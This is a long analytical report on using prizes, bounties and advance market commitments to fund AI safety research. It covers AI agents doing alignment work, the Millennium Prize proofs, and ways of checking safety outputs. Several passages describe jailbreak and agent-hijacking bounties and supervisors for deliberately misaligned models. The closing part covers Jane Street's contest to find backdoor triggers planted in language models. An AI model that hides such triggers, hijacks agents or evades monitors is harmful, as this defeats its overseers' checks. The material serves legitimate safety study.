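# Prizes, challenges and advance market commitments for AI safety research

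## What pull funding is and what it would buy in AI safety

Pull funding is money that a funder promises but pays only when somebody delivers a stated result. Prizes, bounties and promises to buy a future product are all forms of it. With push funding, such as a grant or a salary, the funder pays before the work is done. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) counts prizes among the oldest forms of innovation policy. AI safety research, the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, has so far relied almost entirely on push funding.

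Christopher Snyder, an economist who helped design a $1.5 billion commitment to buy vaccines, says in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that push funding pays for attempts and pull funding pays for success. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is push funding. It has brought together £27 million for alignment research and chosen its first 60 recipients, who are paid even if their ideas fail. Netflix used pull funding when it offered a million dollars for a better algorithm to predict its users' film ratings. Anyone could enter, and winning required a sufficient cut in statistical error on a set of ratings. Three teams joined forces and won the prize after three years, according to the essay *Pulling on AI safety with money*. Netflix didn't have to guess who would succeed, and it paid nothing for failed attempts.

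### Five forms of pull funding

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) describes a funding mechanism by who gets the money, when, and on what conditions. Disputes over prizes tend to start over whether an entry meets the conditions, so the last column below shows who decides.

| Form | Who gets the money | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | The first or best entrant to meet a criterion that the funder announced before the work began | Once, after an entry passes | The organiser or its judges, applying the announced criterion |
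| Milestone prize | An entrant who reaches a stated partial result | On the way to a larger prize | The same organiser or judges |
| Bounty | Anyone who delivers a qualifying result | Each time, for as long as the offer stands | Usually the organisation that made the offer |
| Retroactive prize | People whose finished work has turned out to be valuable | After its value can be seen | A funder, panel or group of voters, using their own judgement |
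| Advance market commitment (AMC) | Any supplier whose product meets a set specification | As buyers take up the product | An assessor who checks the specification, then the buyers |

Some inducement prizes set a performance threshold, while others reward the best entry. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Clancy and colleagues call this an absolute prize. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a relative prize when it gave $2 million to the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. The distinction matters for safety work because a funder who can't say how good a detector of deceptive models ought to be can still offer a relative prize for the best one entered, at the risk that even the best is poor.

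A milestone prize pays teams before the main prize is awarded, so they get some money sooner and have less to finance themselves. In XPRIZE's water desalination contest, a team that desalinates 100,000 litres a day for a month in the semifinal wins $2 million and a place in the 2028 final, where teams must desalinate a million litres a day for a year.

Bounties are the form of pull funding that AI companies already use. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March. Outsiders can report, among other things, text that hijacks another user's AI agent and makes it leak private data or do harm. The behaviour has to recur in at least half of attempts. OpenAI's own teams sort the reports, so the company decides which flaws in its own products count.

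Retroactive prizes don't fit neatly under the definition of pull funding, since often nobody promised them in advance. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The write-up was already out, so the money can't have caused it. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) excludes awards for past achievement, such as the Nobel Prize, from its list of inducement prizes. Delaney's July 2026 post *AI safety prizes*, however, treats paying after the fact for the work that made the most progress as the basic case of pull funding. Both positions make sense, because a retroactive prize pulls only if researchers believe that more such prizes will follow and choose their projects accordingly. For them to believe this, a funder must either promise future prizes publicly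 or have a record of awarding them.

A funder can let other people decide who receives a retroactive prize. In 2021, Optimism, a project in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, divided $1 million among 58 projects based on a vote by 22 people. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (vitalik.eth, 2021), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described the group as a middle way between a small board and a fully public vote.

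In Statecraft's interview, Snyder describes an AMC as a promise to buy a product that hasn't been developed yet, or to add a subsidy when others buy it. The promise is open to any firm that meets the written specification, called a target product profile. The reward grows with the quantity that reaches users. Under a subsidy, a supplier can therefore meet the specification and still earn very little if nobody wants the product, whereas a lump-sum prize would pay it anyway.

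### What counts as a safety output

A safety output is a result that makes AI systems safer or shows how safe they are. Safety as a whole is too big to be one. Clancy and colleagues use AI as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name but not write a solution for, because nobody can yet describe a provably safe system or a test that would confirm its safety. Delaney is similarly pessimistic about writing a detailed technical criterion for a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. These are good reasons not to offer a billion dollars for "safe AI". They apply much less to smaller results, which vary enormously in how easily an outsider can check them. Four examples illustrate the range.

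A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. In AI safety, the theorem would state that a system has a particular property. A reply beneath *Pulling on AI safety with money* calls this kind of formal verification the most obvious target for a prize, more likely for a new model built to be provable than for an existing one. Checking a proof takes little effort, and the funder needn't trust the entrant or understand the proof. But a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving. For example, a proof that a model never prints one particular word could be valid but useless.

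The second example is a detected flaw in a model. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000, twice the earlier sum, for a universal jailbreak against its newest models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. To win, the jailbreak must defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI fixed beforehand, so OpenAI can check a claim by rerunning the input. OpenAI can also choose to give smaller awards for partial wins. Such a flaw is easy to confirm once found, but a long period without reports is hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the bounty may have attracted few capable people.

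An audit tool is a more durable purchase because its buyer can use it on many models. Petri, for example, probes a model's behaviour over many turns of conversation. To judge such a tool, a funder has to know what it should find, which usually means testing it on models whose faults the organisers already know. Delaney sketches a criterion for a related product, a supervisor built on a weak model that flags malicious actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned one. The supervisor would need to reach a minimum reliability within a fixed limit on computing power. A funder can set numbers for both, but a supervisor that catches the organisers' misaligned model may miss one that is misaligned in some other way.

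Conceptual arguments about alignment can also be safety outputs if they change what researchers look for, but they can't be scored against a test set. The AI Alignment Prize, a contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, gave its first $5,000 award to Scott Garrabrant for "Goodhart Taxonomy", an essay on the ways things go wrong when somebody optimises a stand-in for a goal instead of the goal itself. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the essay excellent, and their reading was the only evidence of its quality. A funder who pays for such work therefore has to rely on the judges' opinion of it.

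### When it pays to enter

Under pull funding the people who do the work carry the risk of failure, so a prize produces nothing unless somebody finds the gamble worth taking. Let *V* be the prize, *p* the entrant's chance of winning it, and *c* the cost of trying, in money and in time. A rational entrant works on the prize when

*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose a funder offers $200,000 for an audit tool that meets some criterion, and two researchers estimate that six months of their work would cost $150,000. They should enter only if they think their chance of winning is above 75%, since 0.75 × $200,000 = $150,000. Few research projects have a chance that high. Doubling the prize to $400,000 would lower the required chance to 37.5%.

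The funder could also pay part of the cost up front. In *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, Sayed and Snyder (2026) model a funder that can combine an unconditional payment *R* with a reward for success. The condition becomes *R* + *p* × *V* > *c*. With a $100,000 grant and the original prize, the two researchers in the example need only a 25% chance of success, but the funder loses the $100,000 if they fail.

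The chance of winning, *p*, can be far lower than the chance of solving the problem if others are competing for a single prize. It is also the entrant's own estimate, which the funder can't see. The value *V* includes more than cash. Clancy and colleagues count reputation and property rights among the rewards that an entrant weighs against the cost. The entrant has to find the money to cover *c* before any prize arrives. Delaney points out that some innovators are too poor or too risk-averse to do so, and they will stay out even when the expected reward exceeds the cost.

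### What AI agents change

AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a code runner. As of December 2026, they can take a loosely worded research question in AI safety, form hypotheses, run the experiments and analyse the results without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a trial on how a weak model can teach a stronger one. The trial scored training methods by the share of a performance gap they recovered for the strong model. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine agents, all instances of Anthropic's model Claude, reached 97% after five more days, using 800 hours of agents' work at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The trial used small models, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. Methods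 from later work transferred better. An August paper with the same title, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), tested agents on reducing ten alignment failures. For one of these, deception, the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

If entering costs $18,000 with agents instead of $150,000 with humans, the $200,000 prize is worth trying for at any chance of winning above 9%. The lower cost also makes entry worthwhile for more teams. If exactly one entrant will win and all have the same chance, each of *n* entrants expects $200,000 divided by *n*. At the human cost, only one team can expect to cover its costs, because a second would cut the expected winnings to $100,000 each. At the agents' cost, eleven teams can. At a tenth of that cost, $1,800, 111 could.

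Someone with no staff and no record in the field, whom a grant-maker would have little reason to pick, can rent agents and enter. So can a company with spare computing power, at even lower cost. A funder should expect more good entries from people and organizations it doesn't know, and many more bad ones, because when entering costs almost nothing, it is worth doing with almost any chance of winning. The $18,000 figure would not apply to every problem, though. It paid for progress on a problem with a numerical score that the agents could check as they worked, and the trial did not measure the cost of producing a good conceptual argument.

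### The order of the decisions

A funder first has to decide whether to pay for results at all. Clancy and colleagues reduce this to whether the funder can say which problem to work on, specify what would solve it, and identify the most capable people in advance. Absolute prizes, milestone payments and AMCs suit funders who can do the first two but not the third. If the funder already knows who is best placed to do the work, a grant or contract is usually simpler.

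The funder next chooses a safety output that somebody can check, then sets the success criterion, which is the written test for whether an entry earns the money. For conceptual work, that decision depends mostly on the choice of judges. The funder then sets entry rules on who may take part, how much computing power they may use, and what they must publish. These rules affect how many submissions arrive, and therefore how much sorting is needed before an expert reads any of them.

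It makes sense to set the sum and the deadline only after the earlier steps, because *p* and *c* depend on all of them. A funder who wants a product in regular use, rather than a single result, must also draft a purchase commitment that suppliers will believe years before the product exists.

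## Deciding whether to pay for results or for work

Economists have compared push and pull funding for decades. Which one they favor depends mostly on whether the funder knows how valuable the result would be, what it would cost to produce, and who could produce it.

### What researchers know and funders don't

The standard starting point is *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), in which Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts. A patent's reward grows with the value of the invention, but the inventor charges a monopoly price, which keeps some users away. A prize can leave everyone free to use the result, but the funder has to decide what the result is worth. Under a contract, the funder chooses the researchers and pays them for their work, so it also decides how many people attempt the problem. In Wright's model, a funder who knows as much as the researchers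 can contract for the right amount of research. Patents and prizes become attractive when the researchers know something the funder doesn't.

Patents do little for AI safety, because most of the people who would benefit from a safer model would never buy a licence. That leaves prizes and contracts (or grants), and the choice between them depends partly on what the teams know that the funder doesn't. Suppose an attempt at an audit tool costs $150,000 and ten teams are willing to try. Two of them have a 30% chance of success each, and the other eight have a 3% chance each. Every team knows its own chance, but the funder can't tell which teams are stronger. If the funder spends $300,000 on grants to two teams picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 16%.

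Now suppose the funder offers a $600,000 prize instead. If both strong teams enter, each can expect to win about $153,000, slightly more than its costs. A weak team can expect at most $18,000, so it stays out. The chance of success rises to 51%, and the funder's expected payout is $306,000, about the same as the two grants. But if the funder could recognise the strong teams, $300,000 of grants would buy the same 51% chance, and the teams wouldn't bear any risk. The prize is better only because the teams know how strong they are and the funder doesn't. Delaney makes the same point about AI safety, where applicants often know things about their chances that they can't credibly tell a funder.

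This sorting works because attempts are expensive. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to $1,800, the weak teams enter too. The overall chance of success rises to 62%, but the funder has to check ten entries instead of two.

### Duplicated work and secrecy

Wright also identified a drawback of prizes that contracts avoid. Each entrant considers its own chance of winning but ignores how its entry lowers everyone else's. If the same audit tool is worth $1 million to the public and many teams each have a 30% chance of success, a second team raises the overall chance from 30% to 51%. That adds $210,000 of expected value for $150,000 of work. A third team adds only $147,000 and a fifth about $72,000, so two teams is the best number. But if the funder offers the full $1 million as a prize, five teams will enter, because each can still expect to win about $166,000, more than its work costs. A prize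 equal to the full value of the result is therefore usually too big. In this example, a $600,000 prize would attract only two teams.

Duplicated work isn't always wasteful. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests for *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011). With more competitors, each one made less effort, but somebody was more likely to find an exceptional solution. For problems where nobody knew which approach would work, the second effect was larger. Much of alignment research fits that description, so a safety funder should worry less about having many competitors there than in a contest to make a known method run faster.

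The secrecy that prizes encourage is harder to justify. Delaney warns that prizes discourage open science, because a team that shares an early result, a useful tool or a failed approach helps its rivals. Other teams then spend money rediscovering what the first team kept to itself. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, gives some idea of what rivals lose by not sharing. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company set separate groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. It later collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance. A single organisation can run parallel attempts and pool the results without helping a rival.

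Delaney proposes paying smaller prizes along the way for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners publish them. This recovers some of the lost sharing, though each extra prize needs its own criterion and judging. If a project's main value is in tools and data that everyone will use from the first month, a grant that requires open release is simpler.

### Distorted priorities and entrants without money

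A large prize can also pull people away from more important work, which Delaney sees as a risk even when the prize's criterion is good. The risk is especially high in AI safety because the field is small and its priorities change quickly. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Delaney expects that a prize for a particular approach could be much less relevant within a year. AI agents reduce the risk somewhat, because part of the extra effort comes from computing power that wasn't previously used for safety research, but a few experienced people still have to choose the experiments and interpret them.

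A reply beneath Delaney's post proposes a prize that isn't tied to a specific problem. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first jury one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year being judged, at a total cost of $1 billion. Researchers could then work on whatever they thought most important. But nobody can say in advance what would win, and researchers who can't estimate their chance of winning have little reason to take the gamble. Delaney adds that when a panel chooses, people may try to guess what the judges like and work on looking good.

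Delaney proposes combining a grant with a prize for entrants who can't finance themselves, as in Sayed and Snyder's model. When AI agents do the research, these entrants mostly lack money for computing. A funder can therefore give computing credits upfront to small teams with a plausible plan and reserve cash for results. The credits are push funding, but they cost much less than paying salaries for the whole project.

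Even with credits, a small team may be renting its AI agents from a company that could enter the same contest with a better model. Delaney suggests that annual awards for the best safety papers could exclude work from leading AI companies, partly because academics and independent researchers respond more to cash. But a funder who excludes these companies loses whatever their unreleased models could have found, which may be a lot.

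Delaney advises against public prizes in sensitive areas, and a contest to find ways around a model's protections against biological weapons is an obvious case. A funder can run such a contest privately with vetted entrants, but then loses much of the publicity and many of the unknown entrants that make a prize attractive.

### Whether grants can absorb the money

Delaney has in mind funders who have become rich through AI companies and want to give to AI safety. Accepting money from a company's leaders can damage a researcher's reputation. Delaney thinks a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. A prize also postpones evaluation. Reading grant applications takes up scarce experts' time now, while advanced AI may be able to help judge prize entries later. In the meantime, the donor's money stays invested.

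In 2026, some advocates of pull funding argued that grant-making cannot grow as fast as the money that may soon arrive. They point to Coefficient Giving, where three people investigated more than $140 million of technical AI safety grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. They propose using prizes, bounties and purchase commitments for the money that grant-makers can't allocate quickly enough.

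This position is about staffing and comes without evidence that prizes would do better. A prize spares the funder from choosing among applicants, but somebody still has to write the criterion and judge the entries. If a program can check the entries, one careful criterion might work as easily for $100 million in prizes as for $1 million. In a contest for conceptual essays, experts have to read finished papers instead of proposals, and may well have more of them to read, so hiring more grant-makers would be a better use of money.

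### Effort and credentials when agents do the work

Grant-makers can't see a result in advance, so they rely on signs that usually accompany good results, such as the applicant's record, the research plan and the budgeted hours. Once work starts, they can ask whether people put in those hours. These signs are much less informative when agents do the research, because anyone can buy 800 hours of agents' work, the amount Anthropic used in its trial, and the bill would be the same if the agents made no progress.

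Credentials also become less informative. About 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts on the subject. A grant-maker who judged applicants by their publications on fluid dynamics would probably have ranked these mathematicians low.

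A checked result means the same thing no matter who produced it. OpenAI supplied its proof in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Lean applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a professor, a student or a crowd of agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a human still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians set out to prove. That check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof either.

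The argument applies only to outputs that somebody can check, and many safety outputs can't be checked. When a funder is judging an essay about how advanced models might deceive their developers, the writer's record is some of the best evidence available. That record may become more useful because agents can produce any number of polished essays. So agents strengthen the case for pull funding where results can be checked, but for other work they give a funder more reason to back people whose judgement it already trusts.

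Cheap agents also let the funder do the work itself. If a problem has a numerical score and $18,000 of computing makes good progress on it, offering $200,000 to outsiders is a bad deal. A prize is worth the extra money when outsiders have something the funder can't rent, such as an unusual idea, a better way of organising agents or a stronger model. OpenAI, for example, used an unreleased internal model, which no foundation could have rented to make the same attempt.

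### Evidence that prizes draw effort

The best historical evidence comes from English farming. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by the economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, uses records from 1839 to 1939 of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions for new farm technology. The effect of prizes is hard to measure because organisers may offer them in areas where inventors are already making progress, so a prize can get credit for inventions that were coming anyway. For part of the period, however, the Society rotated its prize categories on a strict schedule, so the timing of a prize didn't depend on how promising the area looked that year.

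Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found that prizes attracted many more competitors. Prizes also affected the quality of patents from the same period, most clearly under the rotation scheme. Inventors switching from other work could not explain the increase, which is some reassurance that the prizes did not distort priorities. The Society's medals had a bigger effect than its prize money.

Medals may not have the same effects in AI safety. A medal helped a manufacturer sell ploughs, and few safety researchers have anything comparable to sell. England also had many people who could tinker with farm machinery. Still, the finding about medals supports Delaney's claim that fanfare can attract far more effort than the cash alone would justify.

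Modern prizes have attracted more spending, but the evidence that they caused it is weaker. In the Ansari XPRIZE, 26 teams from seven countries spent more than $100 million trying to win $10 million. SpaceShipOne won in 2004, after its backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had put in more than $20 million. The total includes a lot of duplicated work, and nobody knows how much the teams would have spent without a prize, so the often-quoted ratio of ten dollars of research for every dollar of prize money doesn't show how much useful research the prize added. Some of the teams hoped to build a business in space tourism, and Richard Branson licensed SpaceShipOne's technology for Virgin Galactic.

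The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, shows that a prize can go unclaimed when its target is too hard to reach. It offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The organisers extended the deadline several times and closed the contest in 2018 without a winner. By then the teams had raised more than $300 million, by the XPRIZE foundation's count. One finalist, the Israeli group SpaceIL, launched its lander in 2019, but it crashed on the Moon.

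The funder kept the grand prize money, as is meant to happen under pull funding, though the organisers had paid out several million dollars in milestone prizes. The teams and their investors bore the rest of the loss. The contest attracted effort worth many times the prize, but a funder who needed a lunar landing by 2018 would not have got one, and would have had no contractor whose progress it could inspect or whose plan it could change. A safety funder who needs a tool before a particular generation of models comes out faces the same risk. If missing the date would do serious harm, it should pay at least one capable team directly and can offer a prize alongside.

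The winner of any of these contests might have done the work anyway. Delaney concedes that a prize pays for valuable work without necessarily causing it. Grants have the same weakness, because a good applicant may have other sources of money. A funder can reduce the waste by choosing problems that hardly anyone is working on and by asking likely entrants, before the launch, what they would do without the prize. It should be most sceptical of companies that need the result for their own products.

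### The Millennium Prize Problems

Supporters of prizes say that a prize rewards a result regardless of who produced it. This should be most true in mathematics, since a proof is either valid or not. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. One of them asks whether a smoothly moving fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the outcomes the Institute's official description accepts as a resolution.

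The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, made an outside estimate using the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, that the agents produced across every problem they tried would cost $15 million, and the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's true cost could be quite different, since it used another model and doesn't pay retail prices.

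On any of these figures, the attempt cost several times the $1 million prize, so *p* × *V* would have been less than *c* even if OpenAI had been certain to win. The money can't have been the reason for the attempt, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Its stated goal was to report on the progress of its models. It started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and tried its new model on all the open ones.

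The prize may still have influenced what OpenAI worked on. The Institute had published exact statements of problems that everyone in the field regarded as important, so a company that wanted to show off a model had a ready-made list of targets. An equally precise and prestigious list of safety problems might attract the same kind of effort at little cost to the funder. But companies would have to want to be seen solving those problems, and they may not if the solutions expose flaws in their own products.

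Nobody can claim a Millennium Prize, so OpenAI's decision not to claim one matters less than it might seem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) bars direct submissions. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet the Institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the world's mathematicians must generally accept the solution. If the Institute decides the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the Institute could not award the prize before September 2028.

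Under the rules, the award also depends on who did the work. They provide for awards to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", and they don't mention AI. The Institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that other people published earlier, and it may include those people in the award. That provision could apply to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had developed the general strategy by proving that related equations can blow up under rougher forces. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), imagined the prize going to the pair because the Institute can't give it to an AI.

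The rules don't cover the fiercest dispute, which was over whether OpenAI had drawn on other researchers' work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been using several companies' AI models on closely related problems for about a year. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that a fluid without viscosity can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether their private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool had played a part. He also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for a competitor.

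OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out, but thought it unlikely, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Bubeck denied trying to take credit from Alpöge and apologised for one remark, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

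OpenAI admits to having heard a rumour, but the Institute's provision on earlier work covers only published insights. Willison suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might now lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first. If so, contestants will have to hide their progress as well as their methods, which makes the secrecy problem worse. Because of the leak, Buckmaster and Alpöge published sooner than they had planned, and the quality suffered. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers could only be described as "AI slop".

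The Clay Mathematics Institute has been careful not to let computer verification alone settle the matter. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled, expressed hope for new human understanding and described the Institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". By the Institute's next statement, a second problem had been solved. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported. No paper explained the proof. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, according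 to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and predicted an arduous route to human understanding. It acknowledged that the Institute wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but stood by their underlying principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It announced no award for either problem.

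The prize depends on who did the work, even though the Lean check did not. That is reasonable for an institute that wants people to understand mathematics and to honour those who advance it. A safety funder has to decide whether it shares those aims. For a detector that catches sabotage by AI agents, good performance on a fair test may be enough, even if nobody can explain how it works. If the output is a proof that a system will stay under human control, engineers need to understand its assumptions before they rely on it, and a 250,000-page proof would be of little use to them. The funder could pay part of the prize when the proof passes the checker and the rest when independent experts can explain it. It could hardly wait two years for general acceptance, because the system might no longer be in use by then.

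## Choosing a safety output that can be checked

A funder that pays for results needs a safety output that somebody can check at a reasonable cost. There are six main ways to check one. Software can check a proof. An entrant can recover something the organisers planted, so the organisers already know the right answer. An entry can score well on test cases its makers haven't seen. A system can withstand attacks by people who are paid if they break it. A physical device can pass tests against a specification. If none of these is possible, experts can read the work and judge its quality.

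This order roughly ranks the outputs by how easy they are to check, starting with those that need the least human judgement. The easiest to check aren't necessarily the best to fund, because a result can be easy to check and still reveal little about whether a model is safe.

### Proofs that software can check

Checking a formal proof takes little more than computing time, which is a big advantage when AI systems can write proofs faster than people can read them. Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that uses computers to find formulas for mathematical constants, held a month-long challenge in July to see whether AI could solve research-level problems. To keep checking manageable, it encouraged entrants to submit formally verified code or code that others could rerun.

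Deciding what to prove is the hard part. The best-known proof about security software is for seL4, the core of an operating system. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification, which took about 20 person-years of work. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code behave correctly, so it doesn't rule out an attack that exploits a flaw in the processor.

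In AI safety, proofs are more promising for the software around a model than for the model itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends data centres that protect models from theft by hostile states, using strict partitions, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and formal methods. A prize could pay for a proof that one component of such a data centre can send data out only by the permitted route. This proof would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether a guard could steal a disk or how the model behaves.

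In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of neural networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks' inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so the researchers could define "the other aircraft is far away" exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of "the model is deceiving its developers". Until somebody writes one, a prize for proving that a model is honest would reward a proof of some other property.

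### Recovering something the organisers planted

Organisers who can't define a fault in general can still put a particular fault into a model and ask people to find it. Checking is then easy, because they only have to compare each answer with the fault they put in, but they have to prepare the model first.

A puzzle can be small, as in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, where entrants examine a network that detects eight features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food. The network represents seven of these features in the usual way, each as a direction in its internal activity. Entrants must identify the eighth and explain how the network represents it. Entrants can also create the faults that others look for. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, held in 2026, one set of teams used language models to hide malicious changes in circuit designs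 and another set tried to find them.

A correct answer shows that a method found a particular planted fault. If the organisers plant many faults of different kinds and include clean models as decoys, they can also estimate how often the method finds planted faults and how often it raises false alarms. Neither figure measures how well the method would find a fault that nobody planted, which is what a safety auditor usually cares about.

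### The Jane Street backdoor puzzle

The most instructive contest with a planted answer so far came from the trading firm Jane Street, which in February 2026 offered $50,000 for finding hidden triggers in language models. Each model had a backdoor, meaning that it behaved normally until somebody gave it a particular kind of input, and then behaved very differently.

There were three large models and a smaller one for practice. The large ones were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Each took up around 600 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, according to saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. Entrants could download the models or use an online service that let them send prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, up to a daily quota. The practice model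 was an altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which a well-equipped hobbyist could run at home.

zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training the backdoors for the puzzle. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prize.

On 23 March, before the contest's results were known, an entrant announced a complete set of solutions. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gave a trigger for each of the three large models: a particular month and year, an invented person's name, and a phrase about a dormant being. The work looked thorough. Over six weeks, Kruger had logged more than 5,000 tests, rented powerful processors to examine the models' parameters, and consulted a panel of five AI models on strategy. Each claimed trigger also passed the same test, in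 which the model refused to repeat a hostile sentence 100 times until the trigger was added. A fellow entrant replied that Kruger had "completely solved the challenge".

Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, and its answers disagreed with Kruger's on every model.

| Model | Jane Street's answer | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi make the model spell out the golden ratio in English | About 15 of roughly 100 entrants |
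| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O, makes the model work out the next board | Three entrants |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Nobody |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which simple rules turn each pattern of cells on a grid into the next. These results come from Jane Street's post-contest update, as relayed by Kruger and summarised by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The update also listed false positives, which had misled many people but were not planted backdoors. Some prompts made a model call itself Claude, some produced output typical of jailbreaks, and one large model sometimes switched to German.

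Kruger posted a correction the same day, under the original claim. The triggers had worked only because models trained to follow instructions readily take on a role. Kruger should have run the same test on many harmless prompts to see how often the model complied anyway. One of Kruger's techniques was among the three winning approaches. It involved comparing the altered model's parameters with those of the public original to find the words that the changes responded to. This had turned up many dots and letter O's, but Kruger had discarded them as noise in favour of "October".

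Careful controls weren't always enough either. zxsimon and a friend searched for inputs that would make the unaltered DeepSeek-V3 produce the same supposed hidden behaviours, and found none that worked reliably. A search for one altered model's supposed behaviour in another also failed. Their answer for the first large model was still wrong, though they had said they weren't confident in it. Entrants could see that a model behaved oddly but had no way to tell whether Jane Street had made it do so. A funder who relied on entrants' own evidence could easily have paid Kruger.

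According to tushard, the warm-up trigger turned out to be broader than the organisers intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. When fine-tuning broadens a trigger like this, an entrant can find an input that activates the backdoor without finding the official trigger, so the rules should state whether any working input counts.

It's also unclear why two of the models went unsolved. Their backdoors may be beyond current methods, but some of the failure may be due to the service. When tushard sent requests to the third large model, they repeatedly stalled and returned nothing, and saladino93 had to rent computers after the service for that model stopped working. Comparing a model with its public original, which worked here, may also be impossible in a real audit, because a developer may have no clean copy of a model that picked up a bad habit gradually during training.

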